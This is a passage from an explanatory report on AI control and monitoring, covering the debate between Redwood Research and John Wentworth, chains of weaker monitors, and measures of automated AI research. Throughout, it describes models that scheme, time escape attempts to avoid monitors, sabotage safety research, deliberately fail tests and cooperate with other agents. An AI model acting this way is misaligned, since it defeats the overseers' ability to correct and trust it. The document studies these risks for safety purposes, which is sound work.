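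Yudkowsky replies that gradual progress doesn't remove the difference between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them. However smoothly capability rises, methods developed while failures were survivable must work the first time a failure would be fatal. He and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. The colleague knows the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

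A gradual rise in ability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a scheming model's chance of escaping human control rises from zero by one percentage point a month, and the model will act only when the chance reaches 60%. Its monitors would see nothing suspicious for five years, followed by an attempt that would probably succeed. A less patient model might act at 10%, perhaps because it expected its developer to replace it soon, and its failure would be a valuable warning. Gradual progress therefore brings warnings only if schemers are impatient, careless or different enough from one another that some act early.

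Barak currently has the stronger argument about the number of warnings, because current models misbehave often and conspicuously. But Yudkowsky questions how useful the warnings are, and more of them wouldn't answer that objection. A developer could repair a monitor after each of 50 failures and still not know whether it would work against a model with a real chance of winning.

Some failures would also give no warning, because people learn of a harm the monitor missed only if it comes to light some other way. If each missed harm has a 30% chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one of ten will is 97%. If each has a 2% chance, it is 18%. An attack on another company is likely to come to light because the victim notices, but a model that quietly spoils a safety experiment may leave no victim to report it. Since developers repair the failures they find, the remaining failures will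 increasingly be ones that nobody notices, and a falling count of known failures may be mistaken for progress.

### The first failure that nobody could correct

In a chain of monitors, the mistake that leads to the first uncorrectable failure may come long before any model could defeat everyone who tried to shut it down. Suppose model 3 is honest but wrongly approves model 4, which is a schemer. Model 4 approves a model 5 that shares its aims, and the approvals continue up to model 9, the first that could resist a shutdown.

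The harm appears only with model 9, but the chain could no longer find the problem once model 4 took over as monitor. Until model 9 is running, people could still correct the mistake by returning to model 3 and starting again, but none of the monitors' reports from model 4 onwards would give them a reason to do so.

The evidence would have to come from outside the chain. Outsiders might notice harm, or model 3 might still catch one of the later schemers. Researchers might also find signs of deception in a model's internal workings. Hubinger considers this last approach promising because a more capable model can become better at acting well during a test, but would less clearly become better at not thinking about the deception. If any of these checks worked even moderately well, the developer would have several chances to discover the mistake between model 4 and model 9.

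Nobody could easily know that the next model was model 9. A capability score wouldn't reveal it because, as Collier points out, whether a system can take over depends partly on how the rest of the world responds. The same model might be easy to contain in a company with strict security but impossible to contain in one without it. A direct test would require giving the model a real opportunity to escape. A staged opportunity is safer, but it works only if the model can't tell that it is staged. Overseers also can't be sure how the model estimates its own chances, and it would act on that estimate.

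A developer might at best narrow the uncorrectable step to a range, such as between model 6 and model 9. If it assumes the step comes at model 9, it can keep learning from failures for longer, but it may make a fatal mistake at model 6, 7 or 8. If it assumes model 6, it has to approve that model and every later one on evidence that doesn't depend on surviving a failure, such as a proof, a physical restriction or a rehearsal on weaker models. That would be slow and expensive, and much of it might prove unnecessary.

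A long record of catch rates from earlier steps may not apply to the first model that people can't stop, even if the gap in ability between the monitor and the model is no wider than before. Every model in that record knew, or could have worked out, that people could still stop it. The catch rates apply to the new model only if it would behave the same way under monitoring even though people couldn't stop it.

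## The view that the results apply only to early transformative AI

Redwood Research, a non-profit that specialises in AI control, has done much to promote monitoring by weaker models. AI control means safety measures that should prevent disaster even if an AI system is misaligned and deliberately tries to defeat them, and a weak monitor is one such measure. Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, quotes a summary in which Redwood's researchers say that developers could control early transformative AI without any fundamental research breakthrough. They don't extend that claim to much stronger systems, and Redwood doesn't claim that monitoring by weaker models would work on a model nobody could stop.

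Measures of this kind rely on observing what an AI system does, without examining its internal workings or changing its aims, so they work only while people and trusted weaker models can recognise harmful behaviour. Redwood's researchers expect that the capability gap would prevent anyone from making "wildly superintelligent" AI safe in this way. They think a developer would have to align it or use another method that does more than watch its behaviour. They therefore want developers to hold off building such systems for as long as weaker ones can solve the critical problems, and suggest that regulation or an international agreement might eventually require this.

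On this view, the experiments only have to predict how a monitor will do against systems not far beyond those already tested, while people can still check its verdicts and switch the systems off. That is a much smaller extrapolation than one to superintelligence, and the evidence supports it better.

But Redwood's researchers don't give a number for how small the gap must be. Buck Shlegeris, one of them, thinks control techniques would probably also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, a term he admits is vague. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, monitors caught all of its attacks on a planted target but very few of its deliberate failures on a multiple-choice test. These results suggest that no single number would work, because a gap that is small enough for one harm can be too wide for another.

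### What safe use of early systems could buy

If monitoring makes early systems safe to use, those systems could help with superintelligence, most directly by doing alignment research, even though monitoring wouldn't work on a superintelligence. One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that few safety researchers think unaided people are on course to align very superintelligent systems within ten years. If such systems arrive that soon and somebody knows how to align them, the key ideas will probably have come from AI. The early systems would then have to propose whole research programmes as well as carry out people's instructions, and a research programme would be much harder for a monitor to judge than a command that deletes a file.

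A defender of Redwood's approach had the more limited aim of building trustworthy AI systems that could replace every human safety researcher but would not be superintelligent. People could then hand the remaining problems to these systems. Another participant, who develops safety tests, thought that building successors at least as trustworthy as people would be notably easier than aligning superintelligence directly. The commenter who had raised the ten-year problem agreed that this would help a great deal, but was nervous about trusting any system enough to stop monitoring it. The approaches that would justify that much trust seemed to have the most unanswered research questions.

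Early systems might also produce evidence that persuades people to slow down. Alex Mallen, another participant, thinks people currently take the risks of racing to superintelligence much less seriously than they would with convincing evidence. He thinks control would help a little by letting researchers do more experiments on deliberately flawed models when the results matter most.

The same reasoning can count against control. A commenter worried that control, by preventing small disasters, would also prevent the alarm that might make people act before a large one. Defenders replied that alignment research has the same drawback, and that catching an attempted attack with a monitor provides evidence without the damage. But a thwarted attempt may be less persuasive. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 only after the attack on Hugging Face, despite the earlier warnings.

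### Research that looks right and isn't

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, divides the future into two stages, early transformative AI and superintelligence, and assigns most of the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of power to superintelligence. He finds it reasonable to put the chance that an early system schemes successfully at 2% to 20%, but he thinks a different failure is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

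In Wentworth's account, a developer asks an early system to work out how to align a superintelligence. The system produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The developer's staff can't test the proposal by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could kill everyone, and their experience with weaker systems has not taught them what to look for. They accept the proposal, build the superintelligence, and notice the mistake too late. The early system did not scheme, so a monitor could detect sabotage perfectly and still not prevent this failure.

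Wentworth lists several variants. The system might flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. The researchers might ask it to criticise its own proposal and get criticisms that sound thorough but miss the fatal flaw. They might establish that it isn't scheming and wrongly conclude that its research must be sound.

Suppose an early system delivers 200 research results. It has sabotaged ten of them, and another 60 contain honest mistakes that the staff won't notice. Without a monitor, 35% of the results are wrong. If the monitor catches 80% of the sabotage and nothing else, it removes eight results, and about 32% of the rest are still wrong. If the system had instead sabotaged 60 results and made honest mistakes in ten, the same monitor would have cut the share from 35% to about 14%. The catch rate is the same in both cases, but how much the monitor helps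 depends on how much of the bad research is deliberate.

Several commenters doubted that a very capable system would produce so much slop. One argued that a system able to solve old puzzles in physics would have shown that it could do better. Wentworth expects such a system to do brilliant work where people can check the answer and poor work on alignment, where they can't. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve, and on questions that are hard to check, evaluators make predictable mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. The Gemini model in the debate-training experiment learned to do this on a small scale. Adding a critic helped, but the researchers could tell only because they had an answer key.

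Another commenter thought that a system as good at alignment research as its users would at least know when its work was bad. Wentworth replied that the system would also have to try to do better, and that ordinary training gives it no particular reason to try.

He also argues that safety methods often fail to carry over even between fairly similar kinds of AI. Suppose, for example, that progress comes from letting models reason for far longer, until a chain of thought resembles the records of a whole society. A person could read only a small fraction of it, and summarising it accurately would be a hard research problem. Some part of it would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. The words also would not reliably reveal their effects, just as a charity can talk constantly about poverty without reducing it. A monitor that reads short chains of thought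 well might therefore raise many false alarms about such a record and still miss real harm.

### What the two sides left unsettled

Shlegeris called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he was not convinced that they justify giving control less than about 20% of AI safety research effort. He thinks that preventing early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research would reduce risk in many circumstances, and that anyone who wants to ignore the problem should have to explain why. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming systems as part of control, though most work until then had dealt with preventing sudden catastrophes, which is simpler to study.

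That wider definition answers part of the criticism, because it makes sabotaged alignment research one of the things control tries to prevent. It doesn't cover honest mistakes. Shlegeris also supports work on those, but he suggests studying them separately, since systems that aren't scheming probably need somewhat different techniques.

About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified where they disagreed but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth acknowledged that he had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's position, and Shlegeris had already said that he had never justified a numerical estimate in detail. Doing so would require complicated forecasts, such as whether an escaped AI would push developers into building a superintelligence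 they couldn't control.

Monitoring experiments can't resolve this disagreement because the experimenters deliberately make the model misbehave. A catch rate of 95%, for example, can't be used to estimate how often a model would scheme on its own.

Shlegeris found it implausible that it wouldn't matter if huge numbers of AI systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann were scheming. Wentworth replied with several ways in which such scheming might never become the main obstacle. For example, reading the chain of thought might still work well enough, or the systems might not cooperate fully with one another. Since that exchange, the drop in monitorability with Astra has made the first possibility less likely, and the agents' cooperation in the July 2026 incident has provided evidence against the second. But Wentworth also suggested that systems at that level might not scheme at all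 by default, and neither the Astra tests nor the incident rules that out.

### A calculation with two stages

One commenter assigned probabilities to Wentworth's two stages and reached a different conclusion. The commenter assumed people had a 90% chance of surviving the early stage and, if they did, a 1% chance of surviving superintelligence. The commenter also assumed that a billion dollars spent on control would cut the early risk from 10% to 5%, and that a billion spent on alignment would raise the chance of surviving the later stage from 1% to 2%.

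| Spending | Chance of surviving both stages |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.90% |
| A billion dollars on control | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95% |
| A billion dollars on alignment | 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that control and alignment are both worth billions, because even 0.05 percentage points is a large benefit when humanity's future is at stake. But alignment brings 18 times the gain, so anyone with only one billion to spend should spend it on alignment. Even perfect control would raise the total only to 1%, because almost everyone who got through the early stage would still be lost in the later one.

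That result depends mostly on the 99% risk assumed for superintelligence. In the example, a billion dollars roughly doubles the odds of surviving one stage, whichever kind of work it pays for. Doubling the odds helps most at the stage where survival is least likely, so the same rule gives quite different answers with different starting chances.

| Chance of surviving early stage | Chance of surviving later stage | Both stages, no spending | With control | With alignment |
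|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 47% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 60% | 47% |

Someone who thinks early systems are the greater danger should therefore fund control first, while Wentworth's conclusion follows if superintelligence is much more dangerous. The commenter also assumed that the same amount of money would improve the odds equally in both fields. Others in the discussion thought progress in alignment was more valuable but harder to achieve. With the original numbers, alignment work could be far harder and still be the better choice, since raising the later chance from 1% to 1.06% would be enough to match control.

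Redwood's researchers would object more to the assumption that control affects only the early stage. They hope that using early systems safely will improve the chance of surviving superintelligence. To match alignment in the original example, control would have to raise that chance from 1% to about 1.9%, as well as halve the early risk. If control lowered that chance below about 0.95%, it would do more harm than good.

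### Whether safer help also speeds up superintelligence

One commenter objected that control could lower the later chance of a good outcome by making early systems more useful to the people building superintelligence. The commenter expected developers to use the systems for that purpose at least as much as for alignment. Suppose that, at the present pace, alignment research needs 20 more years and superintelligence needs ten. If AI makes both ten times as fast, alignment takes two years and superintelligence takes one, so alignment still comes too late. Alignment would come first only if it sped up more than twice as much as the work on superintelligence.

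A defender of control replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives AI developers more options during the early period, but conceded that this doesn't make the objection wrong. The objector thought it applied to most alignment plans that don't include a pause. Another participant suggested that control would help safety research more than capabilities research, because a scheming system would rather sabotage safety research and might find it easier to sabotage, since its measures of success are less clear. The objector wasn't persuaded, because an early system might fear that a superintelligence would destroy it along with humanity, which would give it a reason to sabotage capabilities research.

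In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. They suggest that AI was doing relatively more for safety than the company's research as a whole, although about seven times as much computing power for AI's research still went to other work. The figures don't measure how much faster safety research or other research became.

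Redwood recommends holding off on wildly superintelligent systems while early ones do the necessary work, so its plan includes a remedy for the speed-up. The difficulty is getting developers to follow it, though some agree in principle. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

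Restricting one kind of model can shift work to another, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted Astra over its possible hacking abilities, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the difference. The restriction reduced work on the more dangerous model, as intended, but researchers carried on with almost as much computing power as before. A developer that held off on superintelligence might likewise keep improving the systems just below it, and the gap between those systems and their monitors would keep growing.

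### How far the early period might stretch

Some participants distinguished a third kind of system, between early AI and overwhelming superintelligence, that would be about as intelligent as von Neumann or somewhat more so. One of the people who had asked Wentworth to write his post expected control methods to work on these systems too, though with more difficulty. Developers might have to limit the kinds of work they accepted from them and how many they ran at once.

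Shlegeris agreed that well-tuned versions of basic techniques would greatly reduce the risk, especially if developers tested them on the systems in question. He thought even von Neumann would struggle to keep a lie consistent across several checks that compared his answers. Wentworth replied that a clever liar would keep its answers consistent by choosing a mistake that people naturally make, or one that most experts already believe. Shlegeris thought this problem was probably solvable and was doing research on it. If he is right, the experiments could remain useful for systems more capable than almost every living person, though not for a superintelligence.

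Even before then, people may lose the ability to oversee AI systems because the systems produce too much for anyone to read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper of October 2026, warns that this could happen long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. Its evidence comes from public software projects, where by mid-2026 reviewers were leaving only 36% as many comments per line on code written with AI as they had left on code in early 2024. The figure for other code had also fallen, to 46%, so AI authorship can't be the whole explanation. Redwood counts people among the trusted overseers, but people who no longer read the work contribute little to oversight, however small the capability gap.

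### How anyone would know that it had ended

A developer that relies on monitoring only during the early period needs a way to tell when that period is over. The most detailed public evidence is about how much AI research the companies have automated. In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

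According to the same post, more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. But agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that improves itself without people.

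According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated its research on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, its model Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" is the level just below full autonomy, at which AI completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

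Anthropic also described how it monitored its agents. Automated monitors checked every action, and one of them flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Human reviewers received about 50 of the highest-priority cases each week, or one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Anthropic may have chosen those cases well, but the reviewers would have little chance of noticing for themselves if the monitors began to fail.

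Both companies measured their own progress, and outsiders have few ways to check the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes that evidence as patchy and says almost all of it is disclosed voluntarily. It warns that people may not be able to detect a runaway acceleration in advance, or to rule one out.

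Even people who follow the question closely can disagree widely about the speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a claim that one of Anthropic's models made the company's employees four times as productive. It gives a best guess, with low confidence, that the model made them work about 1.55 times as fast. If labour were the only limit on progress, a year's research would take three months at the higher figure and nearly eight at the lower one. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its automated research was not yet too risky, and objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before full automation. A developer that waits for full autonomy as its signal to act might therefore act too late.

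Even with better measurements, somebody would still have to decide when to stop. A summary of *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes ways to track the process, acknowledges that people still need to work out what to do as full automation approaches. The October paper on comprehension audits similarly objects that neither company has said what value of its figures would make it limit its work. It also argues that control techniques don't provide a point at which automated research has become too risky to continue. They can make a harmful action less likely to succeed, but a developer can keep using them on every new model.

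The paper proposes a stopping point based on human understanding. Independent auditors would choose pieces of research and ask the responsible staff to explain them without help from AI. If the staff couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. Auditors would need to check only a sample. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

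No leading developer has tried these audits, so nobody knows how well they would work. They also wouldn't require staff to explain how a model works internally or why it behaves as it does, since nobody can fully do so at present. A team could pass by understanding its own code and experiments even as the model it was building became too capable for any available monitor to oversee. The audits could reveal that people had lost track of their research, but they couldn't confirm that the capability gap between the model and its monitors was still small enough.

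A developer could set a minimum catch rate for each kind of harm, at a stated rate of false alarms, and agree in advance to stop if the monitor's catch rate on a new model fell below it. This would apply the experiments to the question that Redwood's view leaves open. The rule would cover only harms that the experimenters could plant, not attacks they hadn't thought of. It would also require the developer to act on an unwelcome result. For example, if a monitor that read the model's reasoning had been required to catch at least 50% of deliberate failures on a multiple-choice test, the rule would have stopped Astra, which OpenAI released.
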